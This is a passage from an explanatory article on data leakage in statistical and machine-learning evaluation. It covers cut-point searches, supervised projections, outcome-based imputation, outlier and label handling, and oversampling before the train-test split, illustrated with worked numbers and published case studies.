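In this formula, z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the smallest P-value, φ is the height of the normal curve, and ε is the share of patients at each end of the range where the search tries no cut-points. With ε = 0.1, which the gene database *PrognoScan* uses, a smallest P-value of 0.002 becomes 0.045. Altman gives the same rule of thumb, that a P-value of 0.002 after a search is equivalent to about 0.05.

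Altman applied the correction to a 1997 breast-cancer study by Dettmar and colleagues, which had reported P-values of 0.0224 and 0.0028 for two markers. The corrected values were 0.29 and 0.06. Dettmar and colleagues had also put the two high-or-low variables into a larger model with established risk factors, where one of them was the strongest predictor. That comparison was unfair because only the new markers had benefited from a search.

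The practice continues. Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026), in *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, re-examined a gene that an earlier study had linked to survival in an aggressive brain cancer. When they used the gene's activity as a continuous measurement, they found no consistent association across three groups of patients. They then searched for the best cut-point in each group to see whether they could manufacture one:

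| Patients | Death rate, high group relative to low | P-value after the search | Corrected P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104, China | 1.83 | 0.004 | 0.094 |
| 73, China | 1.79 | 0.030 | 0.50 |
| 153, The Cancer Genome Atlas | 0.71 | 0.083 | 0.70 |

In the largest group the gene even appeared protective. The chosen cut-points also differed, falling about halfway up the range in the first group, two thirds of the way up in the second and a quarter of the way up in the third.

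The same kind of search inflates accuracy. The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire that doctors use to screen for depression. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) took data from 44,503 people who had answered it and treated them as a complete population. The best cut-off for this population was 8, which caught 80.4% of the people with depression (the sensitivity) and correctly cleared 82.0% of those without it (the specificity). The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and picked the best cut-off in each, which ranged from 2 to 21. On average, sensitivity was 6.4 percentage points too high and specificity was 0.6 points too high, so the higher sensitivity did not come from lower specificity. With samples of 1,000 people, the excess in sensitivity fell to 1.8 points. When the cut-off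 was fixed at 8 in advance, there was essentially no bias at any sample size.

Searching for a cut-point in the training cases alone, as with the hospital's age cut-off, keeps this bias out of the held-out score. An analyst can also choose one without using the labels. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, suggests splitting patients at the median or into three equal groups, as long as researchers choose the scheme without looking at the data.

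### Supervised projections

A projection replaces thousands of features with a few weighted sums, called components, which are easy to plot. The best-known method, principal component analysis (PCA), does not use the labels. It uses weights that make the sums vary as much as possible between cases. Partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), which is popular in chemistry and in studies of blood metabolites, uses weights that make the sums vary with the label.

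For two equal classes and features on the same scale, PLS-DA's first component weights every feature by the gap between its class averages. This is close to the summed score that separated the classes in 5,000 features of noise, except that it uses all the features instead of the top 100. With n cases and p features of pure noise, each squared gap averages 4/n, so the weighted sums differ between the classes by about 4p/n. Their standard deviation within a class is about √(4p/n). The classes are therefore

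separation = 2√(p/n)

standard deviations apart. For 50 cases and 5,000 features, that is 20 standard deviations. On a plot the classes would form two tight clouds with a wide gap between them, though the labels were random.

Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, generated random points, labelled them at random and ran PLS-DA on them. Once there were at least twice as many features as cases, it could separate the classes perfectly. The table sets their cross-validated errors beside the separation that the formula predicts:

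| Features per case | Predicted separation on the first component | Cross-validated error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 53% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 53% |
| 20 | 8.9 | 50% |
| 200 | 28 | 48% |

The plots improve steadily while the cross-validated error stays at chance. Leakage does not bias this error because cross-validation repeated the projection in each fold. Computing the components once from all the cases would bring the error close to zero, just as selecting features with all the labels does.

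Other supervised projections have the same weakness. Linear discriminant analysis finds the weighted sum of features that best separates the classes relative to the spread within them. With 50 cases and 49 or more noise features, it can generally find a sum that gives every case in a class exactly the same value. The leak in supervised principal components is easier to miss in a code review, because the labels are used only to select the features most strongly related to the target, before ordinary PCA is run on them.

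Real data can produce equally misleading plots. Bevilacqua and Bro (2020), in *Can We Trust Score Plots?*, used 838 blood samples from women who were healthy at the time, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within five years. They fitted a variant of PLS-DA to 240 samples, and the plot of those samples showed almost perfect separation between the women who would develop cancer and those who would not. The plot of the remaining samples showed no such separation. Bevilacqua and Bro had deliberately used few samples to cause this problem, and the original study used many more and did not have it.

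They recommend cross-validating the plot itself, so that each case's position comes from a projection fitted without it. Because the axes can flip or rotate between folds, the analyst also has to align each fold's projection with the one fitted to all the data before combining the points. In both their simulated data and the cancer data, plots made this way looked like plots of the separate test samples, with the classes largely overlapping.

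## Should the outcome be used to fill in missing values?

Imputation can put label information into existing columns, whereas target encoding and supervised projection use the labels to create new ones. The outcome is often one of the best predictors of a missing value, and medical statisticians commonly advise analysts to use it for imputation. In a classifier, this can make noise look almost perfectly predictive.

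### Ten columns of noise

Suppose a table has 200 cases, half positive and half negative, and a feature drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Half of the feature's values are missing at random. Before splitting the data, the analyst fills each gap with the average of the measured values in that case's class. By chance, these averages are 0.11 for positive cases and −0.08 for negative ones.

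Every filled cell now holds one of two exact numbers, one for each label. A decision tree can isolate each number with a cut-off on either side, such as 0.109 and 0.111, because measured values rarely fall in such a narrow range. It classifies the filled half of the cases perfectly and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 50% + 25% = 75%. With ten such features and independent gaps, only about one case in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 has no missing values. In the other 99.9%, at least one filled cell identifies the label.

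Logistic regression benefits much less. It gives each feature a single weight, so the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the feature increases, and the model can't pick out a narrow range. With ten features, the differences between the constants are mostly too small to help, because the measured values run from about −2 to 2, and the accuracy is only about two thirds. Anyone comparing the two methods on this table would conclude that decision trees are far better at finding subtle patterns.

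As with the hospital's cholesterol readings, calculating the class averages from the training cases alone does not stop the leak. If the analyst fills the held-out gaps with the overall average, the leak disappears and the accuracy drops to 50%. But the classifier has still learned to rely on the class averages, which no new case will contain. This would also reduce the accuracy of a classifier with useful features.

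### Forecasting civil wars

Something similar happened in political science when Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016) tried to predict where civil wars would begin. In *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, their random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.94, while three logistic regression models from earlier research scored between 0.69 and 0.90.

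Kapoor and Narayanan checked this result and others like it. Starting from 124 papers, they found 12 that predicted civil war, tested the predictions on held-out data, and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex machine learning outperformed logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in only those four, and all four had leakage.

Muchlinski and colleagues trained their models on data that Hegre and Sambanis published in 2006, and tested them on a separate dataset. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, which their paper did not report, and 70 of the 90 features had no test values. The researchers filled the gaps in both datasets together with `rfImpute`, an R function that trains a random forest to predict the target, then fills each gap with a weighted average of other cases' values. The cases that the forest most often sorts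 into the same branch as the incomplete case get the most weight, and these tend to share its label.

The appendix to an earlier version of Kapoor and Narayanan's paper, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), traces the leak through the random forest's most important feature, agricultural exports as a share of GDP. The measured values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the imputed values in the training data did not overlap. In the test set, the values for peaceful cases clustered in nearly the same narrow range as in the training set. Unlike logistic regression, a random forest can learn such a range.

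Kapoor and Narayanan also simulated the problem with a single feature that averaged one standard deviation higher in war cases. On complete data, no classifier could be right more than 69% of the time. With 95% of the values missing, that limit fell to 51%. But when they ran `rfImpute` on the training and test sets together, measured accuracy rose as they deleted more data.

Two later papers reused the imputed training data, one by Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and one by Wang (2018), whose comment on the original paper has the same title. Colaresi and Mahmood split the data by year, and Wang used cross-validation. Neither precaution worked, because the labels of all the cases had already influenced the filled-in values. (The imputed dataset also recorded "peace" in 777 rows where the original had no outcome.) Kapoor and Narayanan went back to the original data and imputed it again:

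| Paper | Model | Reported AUC | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| | Best logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Random forest | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AdaBoost (boosted trees) | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| | Best logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Leakage may not explain the whole fall from 0.94 to 0.64, because Kapoor and Narayanan also had to change the imputation method. `rfImpute` can't fill a column with no values, so they used another R package, `mice`, and fitted it to the training set. They also warn that a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor basis for judging any model.

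The corrected figures for the other two papers may still be too high. Kapoor and Narayanan ran `rfImpute` separately on the training and test data, but the function requires the target, so the test labels presumably still influenced the imputed test values. They describe these results as a possible upper bound for a different reason. A model in use may receive its cases one at a time and have no batch to impute from.

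Other researchers had already examined the original paper without noticing the imputation. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong* (2019), objected that Muchlinski and colleagues had used the same cross-validation both to tune their model and to estimate its error. Muchlinski and colleagues replied to them and to Wang with revised code that still contained the imputation error.

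### Why statisticians include the outcome

Medical researchers often want to estimate an effect, such as how much higher cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease. They usually handle missing values with multiple imputation. They replace each missing value with a random draw from the plausible values, repeat this to make several completed tables, analyse each table and combine the results. The standard advice is to let the draws depend on the outcome.

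Using the outcome to impute missing predictor values can make the estimated coefficients more accurate, although it looks circular, since the analyst uses heart disease to fill in cholesterol and then measures how well cholesterol predicts heart disease. Moons, Donders and colleagues (2006) concluded in *Using the outcome for imputation of missing predictor values was preferred* that including the outcome "is no self-fulfilling prophecy". They used data on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They took five predictors with no missing values, deleted some values, imputed them and compared the results with those from the full data, repeating this 1,000 times. Multiple imputation gave coefficients close to the true ones when it included the outcome, and much too small when it did not.

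D'Agostino McGowan, Lotspeich and Hepler (2023), in *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model*, work out the reason with a small example. An outcome y rises by 2 for each unit of a feature x. Some 37.5% of the x values are missing, and a second feature z gives partial information about them. The table shows the slope that an analyst would estimate after filling the gaps in four different ways:

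| Filled with | Outcome left out | Outcome included |
|---|---|---|
| A single best guess | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Random draws | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. On complete data that is 2.5/1.25 = 2. Best guesses from z alone vary too little, which reduces the variance to 0.875, but they reduce the covariance in the same proportion, to 1.75, so the slope is still 2. Random draws restore the variance to 1.25. If the draws don't depend on y, the added randomness is unrelated to y, so the covariance stays at 1.75 and the slope falls to 1.4. Draws that depend on y also restore the covariance to 2.5.

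Best guesses that use y have the opposite fault, a slope that is too steep. The covariance is right, but the variance is only 1.175 because the filled values all lie exactly on the fitted line. The class averages in the noise example and the weighted averages from `rfImpute` are both best guesses of this kind. The statisticians' advice doesn't cover them because it applies only to random draws.

Where the advice to include the outcome applies, ignoring it can hide a real effect. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues describe an early version of QRISK, a widely used model of cardiovascular risk, whose developers left the outcome out of their multiple imputation. The coefficient for the cholesterol ratio, a known risk factor, was 0.00 for both women and men. When the developers included the outcome, it became 3.22 for women and 3.30 for men.

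### Why the wrong slope can predict better

If some new patients have missing readings, the hospital has to fill the gaps without using the outcome, and the best slope for those patients may differ from the true one.

Suppose new cases in the example also lack x 37.5% of the time, and the analyst fills the gaps with random draws based on z. Predicting y with the true slope of 2 then gives an average squared error of 4.0, while the biased slope of 1.4 gives 3.55. The smaller slope does better because a randomly drawn x is less informative about y than a measured one. Using best guesses from z instead, with a slope of 2, avoids the added randomness and lowers the error to 2.5.

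Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, found much the same in a simulation of medical risk models. They generated 10,000 records at a time, with 10% of patients having the outcome, and tried 864 combinations of settings. When new patients could have missing values, leaving the outcome out of the imputation from the start made the predicted risks more accurate. Including it in training gave better coefficients under multiple imputation but worse predictions. Best guesses that used the outcome did badly throughout.

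The two recommendations don't conflict, because they serve different goals. An analyst who wants to know the effect of true cholesterol should include the outcome when she draws random values to replace the missing ones. If she wants to predict from incomplete records, she should fill the gaps in her training data the same way she will have to fill them in new cases, without the outcome. Researchers still mix these up. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (2025), a simulation based on health records, used single rather than multiple imputation because its model was for prediction, but included the outcome in the imputation model.

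### Imputing for prediction

For the hospital's classifier, the right procedure depends on whether clinics will use it on patients who have no cholesterol reading. If they will, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Set aside the 50 held-out patients.
2. Using the 150 training patients, fit an equation that predicts cholesterol from age, weight and blood pressure, but not from heart disease.
3. Fill the training patients' gaps with the equation's predictions, and train the classifier.
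4. Fill the held-out patients' gaps with the same equation, and score the classifier's predictions.
5. Keep the equation with the classifier, and use both for new patients.

In cross-validation, she repeats the first four steps for every fold. If she fits the equation with `mice`, she has to remove heart disease from the inputs, because the package includes the outcome by default.

Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, recommend this kind of imputation partly because it is easy to use in a clinic. With a stored equation, a clinic needs only the new patient's record, while standard multiple imputation requires the original patients' data and a fresh run for each prediction. In their simulations, it also gave less biased performance estimates than dropping incomplete patients, even when only 5%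 of one feature's values were missing. They insist on resampling patients before imputing, but their worked example doesn't quite do this, because some of its test records come from a table they imputed as a whole. This should matter little, since imputing without the labels barely changes the score.

If clinics will always measure cholesterol before using the classifier, the analyst can properly use the outcome to fill in missing cholesterol values in the training data. She can make several completed versions of the data, drawing each missing value at random from a distribution that depends on whether the patient has heart disease, then train a model on each version and combine the coefficients. New patients will have no missing cholesterol values, so she will never need their unknown labels to fill them in.

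Testing such a classifier is harder when some held-out patients lack a reading. Using only patients with complete records requires no labels to fill in values, but those patients may differ from the rest. For this situation, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, recommend multiple imputation that includes the outcome, in both training and validation. This breaks the learn-predict separation, because each held-out label helps determine the features used to predict it. Their aim is to estimate how the classifier would have performed if no readings had been missing.

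Sisk and colleagues found that this came close to the true performance under multiple imputation, with small differences in how well the predicted risks matched the real ones. It failed badly when each missing value was filled with a single best guess. The method is defensible when few values are missing and clinics will have complete data. In a test set like the civil-war one, the score would mostly reflect the imputation. If new patients may have missing values, Tsvetanova and colleagues instead advise using the same imputation method in training and validation.

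### When the gap itself is informative

Doctors often order a test because they suspect a disease, so the absence of a result can help predict the outcome. Suppose they measured cholesterol in 48 of the 60 patients who later fell ill, but in only 56 of the 140 who stayed well. Then 46% of the patients with a reading fell ill, compared with 12.5% of those without one. A missingness indicator, a yes-or-no column showing whether a value is missing, would have an AUC of 0.70 here without using the readings.

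The indicator is legitimate if the doctors decided which tests to order before the moment of prediction, for example because of a patient's family history. A new patient's record will then contain the same information. If they ordered some of the tests later, after chest pain had revealed the disease, the indicator leaks the label, just as the use of anti-hypertensive drugs did in the hypertension study.

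The fourth civil-war paper, by Kaufman and colleagues (2019), had an extreme version of this leak. Its features included the estimated length of the war and the aims of the rebels, which were blank unless a war had begun that year. Kaufman and colleagues replaced the blanks with zeros, so a zero meant that no war had begun. Other columns recorded wars directly. The best model was 99.0% accurate, but after Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leaks, none of the models did better than predicting that each country would stay as it had been the year before, which was right 97.5% of the time.

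Leaving out the missing-value indicator does not necessarily prevent a model from detecting which values were missing. If the analyst fills every gap with the median, a decision tree can isolate that value and use it as an indicator. She therefore has to ask why values are missing even if she imputes without the labels.

A legitimate indicator can also stop working when doctors change their habits. If the hospital began to measure everyone's cholesterol, a classifier that relied only on the indicator would put every patient's risk at 46%, although only 30% fall ill. Sisk and colleagues found that when missingness depended on the outcome, adding an indicator gave better predictions than having complete data if the new data still had gaps, but made predictions worse if it had none.

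How a hospital presents the model can change doctors' habits in ordering tests. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* contrasts software that flags high-risk patients automatically with a score chart that doctors fill in by hand. Doctors who never see the inputs may go on ordering tests as before, but a chart with a space for cholesterol prompts them to measure it. Moving the model to another hospital creates a similar risk, according to the review *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, because the rules for ordering tests may differ.

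Missing-value indicators are usually a bad choice for estimating effects. *A gentle introduction to imputation of missing values* (Donders, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2006) reports that they almost always bias the estimates. For prediction, the choice can vary by feature. In *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction*, the researchers plan to treat a missing entry for a condition such as diabetes as meaning the patient doesn't have it. They will use indicators for blood tests that doctors may not have ordered, and multiple imputation for features they expect every new patient's record to contain.

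## How do removing, relabelling and balancing rows depend on the target?

Deleting a patient's row, changing a patient's label and duplicating a patient's row are also preprocessing. These steps affect which cases the classifier learns from, and also which cases it is tested on if the analyst does them before the split. She often chooses the rows by looking at their labels.

### Deleting the awkward cases

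Suppose a blood protein averages 50 in well patients and 60 in ill ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and the groups are the same size. The best cut-off is 55, which classifies 69% of patients correctly. An analyst decides that some patients look wrong for their group, so she deletes the 10% of ill patients with the lowest levels (below about 47) and the 10% of well patients with the highest (above about 63).

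The cut-off had misclassified every patient she deleted. The correct classifications are all still there, but she now divides them by fewer patients, so the accuracy rises to 69/90 = 77%. If a classifier has accuracy A and the analyst deletes a share r of the cases, all of them misclassified, then

new accuracy = A/(1 − r)

This works just as well if the protein is noise, with the same average in both groups:

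| Share deleted from each class | Accuracy, real difference | Accuracy, pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 50% |
| 10% | 77% | 56% |
| 20% | 86% | 63% |
| 30% | 99% | 71% |

If she deleted such patients only from the training rows, the accuracy on the held-out patients would still be 69%.

Researchers can get the same inflation without deleting anybody if they recruit only clear cases. A study of a diagnostic test might compare patients who are obviously ill with healthy volunteers, although doctors will use the test on people with vague symptoms. In *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) found that studies with a separate control group gave a diagnostic odds ratio about three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients. This ratio is the odds of a positive test among the ill divided by the odds among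 the well. For a test that is right for 80% of each group, the ratio is 16, and tripling it to 48 would make the test look right for 87%.

### Outliers within and across classes

Analysts more often delete a row because one of its readings is extreme. A common rule is to drop any row with a reading more than two or three standard deviations from the average, and the analyst has to decide whether to take that average over all rows or within each group.

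Experimental psychologists remove outliers both within each group and across all the data, according to *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis* (André, 2021). André simulated experiments in which both groups came from the same distribution, so any significant difference was a false positive. The simulations covered samples of 50 to 250, three distribution shapes, three measures of how extreme a value is, and several cut-offs. Removing outliers separately within each group raised the false-positive rate from the usual 5% to as much as 43%, while removing them across all the data never inflated it.

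Removing outliers separately within each group exaggerates chance differences. Suppose an analyst deletes readings more than two standard deviations from their own group's average. By chance, the control group averages 48 and the treatment group 52, both with a standard deviation of 10. She therefore keeps readings from 28 to 68 in the control group and from 32 to 72 in the treatment group. She deletes a reading of 70 only if it comes from the control group, and a reading of 30 only if it comes from the treatment group. Both deletions push the averages further apart. They also make the readings look less variable than they are, which makes the difference look more certain.

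André concluded that any exclusion rule should be blind to the hypothesis. Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, replied that blind removal can also mislead, and that André had simulated only groups with identical distributions. Karch gave two groups the same average but made one four times as variable, with a long tail of high values. Removing everything more than three standard deviations from the overall average took far more high values from the variable group, which lowered its average and created a false difference. With samples of 250, the false-positive rate was 61%. When the groups did differ, blind removal usually made the difference look too small. In one typical case, the difference shrank by 18%, and only 56% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

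Villanova (2023), in *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, defends removing outliers within groups when removing them across groups would worsen an existing selection bias. The right choice therefore depends on how the bad values got into the data, which an analyst can seldom tell from the values alone.

For a classifier, removal within classes is the worse of the two. On the blood protein, a limit of two standard deviations keeps ill patients between 40 and 80 and well patients between 30 and 70, so every remaining reading above 70 belongs to an ill patient. The hospital can't apply this rule to a new patient with a reading of 75, because the rule keeps ill patients with that reading and removes well ones, and the hospital doesn't yet know which the patient is. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the removal inflates measured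 accuracy modestly, from 69% to 70%, or to 72% with a limit of 1.5 standard deviations.

Removing outliers with the same limits for both classes can't make a worthless feature look predictive, because a feature with the same distribution in both classes will still have the same distribution in both afterward. But the test set will no longer represent the patients the hospital will see. Limits of two standard deviations around the overall average would mostly remove ill patients with very high levels and well patients with very low ones. These patients are the easiest to classify, so the measured accuracy would fall to 68%.

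Karch advises correcting or deleting values that are clearly errors, keeping other outliers, and using methods that tolerate them. This also suits classifiers. An age of 200 is a typing error whatever the patient's diagnosis, but whoever decides less obvious cases should not see the labels. If the hospital doesn't want to make predictions for patients with extreme readings, it can set limits using the training data, apply them to new patients too, and report how many patients it excludes.

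### Hard cases and wrong labels

Some cases are difficult because the recorded label is wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for such errors in ten widely used AI test sets. They trained models to predict the labels and flagged cases where the prediction clearly conflicted with the label. Five paid workers then checked each flagged case, except in the two datasets with the most flags, where they checked only a random sample. The workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels on average, which implied that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the figure was about 6%.

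Correcting such errors is worthwhile, because a good classifier loses marks whenever it gives the right answer to a case with a wrong label. The alternative of deleting every case that classifiers find hard inflates the score. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied the 1,892 ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. People had since relabelled the whole set from scratch, so Guo could check why the classifiers failed:

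| Photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong | Share |
|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 61% |
| The label was right, but the photograph showed several labelled objects | 26% |
| The label was right, there was one object, and no classifier named it | 11% |

Across all of ImageNet, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. When every classifier fails on a photograph, that strongly suggests a bad label, but deleting all such photographs would also remove the ones that are truly hard. Because these failures make up 3.8% of the set, deleting them would raise a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 80/96.2 = 83% without improving the classifier. Builders of deliberately hard benchmarks keep only the failures, which keeps the bad labels along with the hard photographs. In one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, Guo found that 32% of the photographs from ImageNet had no correct label.

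### Correcting labels only where the model disagrees

Checking every label is expensive, so researchers often check only the cases where a model disagrees with the label. This favours the model. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases in two classes, 50 of them mislabelled, and a model gives the true answer for 900. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the wrong labels, the cases divide like this:

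| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 855 | 45 |
| Model wrong | 95 | 5 |

The model matches the label in 855 + 5 = 860 cases, so its measured accuracy is 86%. A reviewer checks the 140 disagreements and corrects the 45 wrong labels among them. Measured accuracy rises to 90.5%, slightly above the true 90%, because nobody checked the five cases where the model agreed with a wrong label. An equally accurate model whose mistakes are independent of the first model's would score only 89.6% on the corrected labels, because it gets most of those five cases right and these correct answers are counted as errors.

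The bias here is only half a percentage point, but two things can make it larger. A model trained on data with the same labelling faults will tend to repeat them. If it repeated 25 of the 50 wrong labels, the score after the review would be 92.5%. The model's answer may also sway the reviewer. If she wrongly accepted it in a fifth of the 95 cases where the original label was right, the score would be 92.4%.

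*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) measured this kind of influence by comparing annotators who saw a suggested class with those who did not. Suggestions clearly swayed annotators on some collections of photographs, including one of kitchen objects, but had little or no effect on another, KITTI. Northcutt and colleagues' results also suggest this influence. On the same flagged ImageNet photographs, the paid workers chose the model's label for 25% and experts chose it for 18%. The experts more often answered that neither label was right, and they spent 67 seconds on each photograph, compared with five for the workers.

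Flagging also misses many errors. When the experts checked ImageNet photographs that had not been flagged, they found a problem with 16% of the labels, against 41% for flagged ones. Since 89% of the photographs were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of the total from 6% to nearly 20%. (More than half of the problems among unflagged photographs were cases where two labels were both valid. Guo counts those as correct, which helps to explain the lower figure of 11.1%.)

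Reviewing labels that differ from models' answers is a sound way to show that a dataset contains at least a certain number of errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) does this, with experts checking the labels. Such a review is much weaker evidence of how good the models are. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), people corrected a test of which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence, after models had helped choose which labels to review. On the 211 items whose label changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost five. This is good evidence that it had not simply memorized the old labels. But some of the gain was to be expected, because items were more likely to be reviewed if models' answers differed from their labels.

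The same doubt applies to Northcutt and colleagues' most surprising result. Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the corrected photographs alone, the best model, NASNet, fell to 29th place, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suggested that large models had learned the labelling mistakes. However, they had used a ResNet-50 to flag the photographs, and they included a photograph in this group only if the workers preferred the label ResNet-50 had proposed. This selection favours ResNet-50, which came second, and probably also ResNet-18.

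A fair procedure has to choose and judge the cases without favouring any model:

1. Review every test label if possible. Otherwise, review all the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest.
2. Mix the flagged and unflagged cases together, and hide the original labels and the models' answers from the reviewers.
3. Ask at least two people to label each case independently, and let them answer "several of these" or "none of these".
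4. Score every model on the same corrected labels, and give each randomly sampled case enough weight to represent the cases that nobody reviewed.
5. Report the score on the original labels as well, with the number of labels changed and cases dropped.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 are flagged. The reviewers check all the flagged cases and a random 900 of the other 9,000, so each sampled case counts as ten. If a model is right on 600 of the flagged cases and 846 of the sampled ones, its estimated accuracy is (600 + 8,460)/10,000 = 90.6%.

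The last step matters because even a full relabelling usually drops some cases. Northcutt and colleagues found 2,916 bad labels in ImageNet, but the workers agreed on a single replacement for only 1,428, so the corrected scores leave out the other 1,488. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the wrong answers and removed the ambiguous questions in a yes-or-no test of whether AI models see objects that are not in a picture. The ranking of the models changed considerably, but the test no longer had equal numbers of yes and no answers, which made plain accuracy less reliable. Because the ambiguous questions were removed, scores on the cleaned test describe performance only on clear ones.

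### Copies on both sides of the split

A classifier can get high accuracy by ignoring a rare class, so analysts often balance the classes before training. Random oversampling does this by copying cases from the rare class. The hospital has 60 ill patients and 140 well ones, so the analyst would add 80 copies of ill patients, giving 40 patients one extra row and 20 patients two.

If she does this before five-fold cross-validation, the copies end up in different folds. An ill row with one duplicate has about an 80% chance of having that duplicate in the training data, and a row with two duplicates has about a 96% chance of having at least one there. Overall, about 87% of the ill rows in each test fold have an identical copy in the training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels all of these correctly by matching them to their copies. Even if every feature were noise, it would be right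 on about 79% of the rows, when its accuracy should be 50%.

SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new cases instead of exact copies. It takes a case from the rare class, picks one of its nearest neighbours in the same class (usually from the closest five), and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

new case = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ between 0 and 1

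For example, if one ill patient is 60 with a cholesterol of 6.0 and another is 64 with 7.0, then λ = 0.25 gives a synthetic patient aged 61 with a cholesterol of 6.25. If one of the real patients is later put in the test set, the training data contain a close imitation of that patient with the label "ill". Some synthetic patients also end up in the test set, near the real patients they came from.

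The remedy is to split the data first and then oversample only the training cases in every fold, so that the test fold keeps its real patients in their real proportions. Another option is class weighting, which creates no new rows and makes each mistake on an ill patient count 140/60 ≈ 2.3 times as much in training. With either method, the predicted risks will be too high unless the analyst adjusts them, because the classifier learns as if half of all patients fell ill.

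### Predicting premature birth

A public database holds 300 recordings of electrical activity in the womb, 262 from pregnancies that went to term and 38 from pregnancies that ended early. Many researchers have reported near-perfect predictions of early birth from these recordings. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine learning studies that used them and suspected that 11 had oversampled before splitting the data into training and test sets.

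Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt the methods of all 11 studies, filling in missing details as favourably as they could. Seven of the studies reported AUCs, which ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, and the other four reported accuracies of 83% to 97%. The rebuilt methods came close to these figures only when Vandewiele and colleagues oversampled before the split. When they split first, the 11 AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.62. For the seven studies with a reported AUC, oversampling before the split inflated the rebuilt AUC by 0.36 to 0.49. This is indirect evidence that the original researchers oversampled before splitting, but 11 close matches are hard to explain otherwise.

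Oversampling helped a little when done properly, raising the AUC by roughly 0.03 to 0.10 in most cases. In another test, on 10,000 cases of pure noise with 10% labelled positive at random, the AUC was 0.95 when SMOTE was applied before splitting the data and 0.48 when it was applied afterwards.

### How the inflation grows with imbalance

When the classes are more unequal, the analyst needs more synthetic cases to balance them, so more of them can leak. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2024) tested this on 15 datasets from radiomics, which uses measurements of medical scans to predict diagnoses. Oversampling before cross-validation inflated the AUC by up to 0.34. As a rule of thumb, the inflation grew by about 0.10 each time the ratio of the larger class to the smaller rose by one, until the AUC approached its maximum of 1.

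Undersampling, which deletes cases from the larger class, inflated the AUC by at most 0.04. It creates no copies that could end up in both the training and test sets. Undersampling the whole table before splitting it is still a mistake, because this changes the class proportions in the test set. Suppose a classifier is right for 80% of ill patients and 80% of well ones. If 30% of patients are ill, 63% of those it flags are ill. On a balanced test set, this figure would be 80%.

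Demircioğlu also searched for radiomics papers from 2023 that mentioned class imbalance or resampling, and found that 5 of 34 had probably resampled before splitting. One earlier study claimed to detect bone metastases that radiologists cannot see on a CT scan, with an AUC of 0.85. According to its description, the oversampling came before the split, and Demircioğlu estimates that the true AUC is closer to 0.65 or 0.70. Another study predicted which thyroid cancers had spread to the lungs, using data from 9,738 patients, of whom 212 had lung metastases. It reported an AUC of 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling, and the lower figure is probably more accurate.

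### The Telco benchmark

The IBM Telco dataset describes 7,043 customers of a fictional phone company, 27% of whom left. Researchers often use it to test classifiers that predict which customers will leave, and several have reported accuracies of 95% to 99%. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, ran ten kinds of classifier on it, with 15 random splits each. The F1 score in the table combines the share of departing customers that the classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct:

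| Method | When applied | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | After the split | 77% | 0.58 |
| SMOTE | Before the split | 84% | 0.84 |
| Class weighting | Correct order | 77% | 0.57 |
| Class weighting | Leaky order | 77% | 0.57 |

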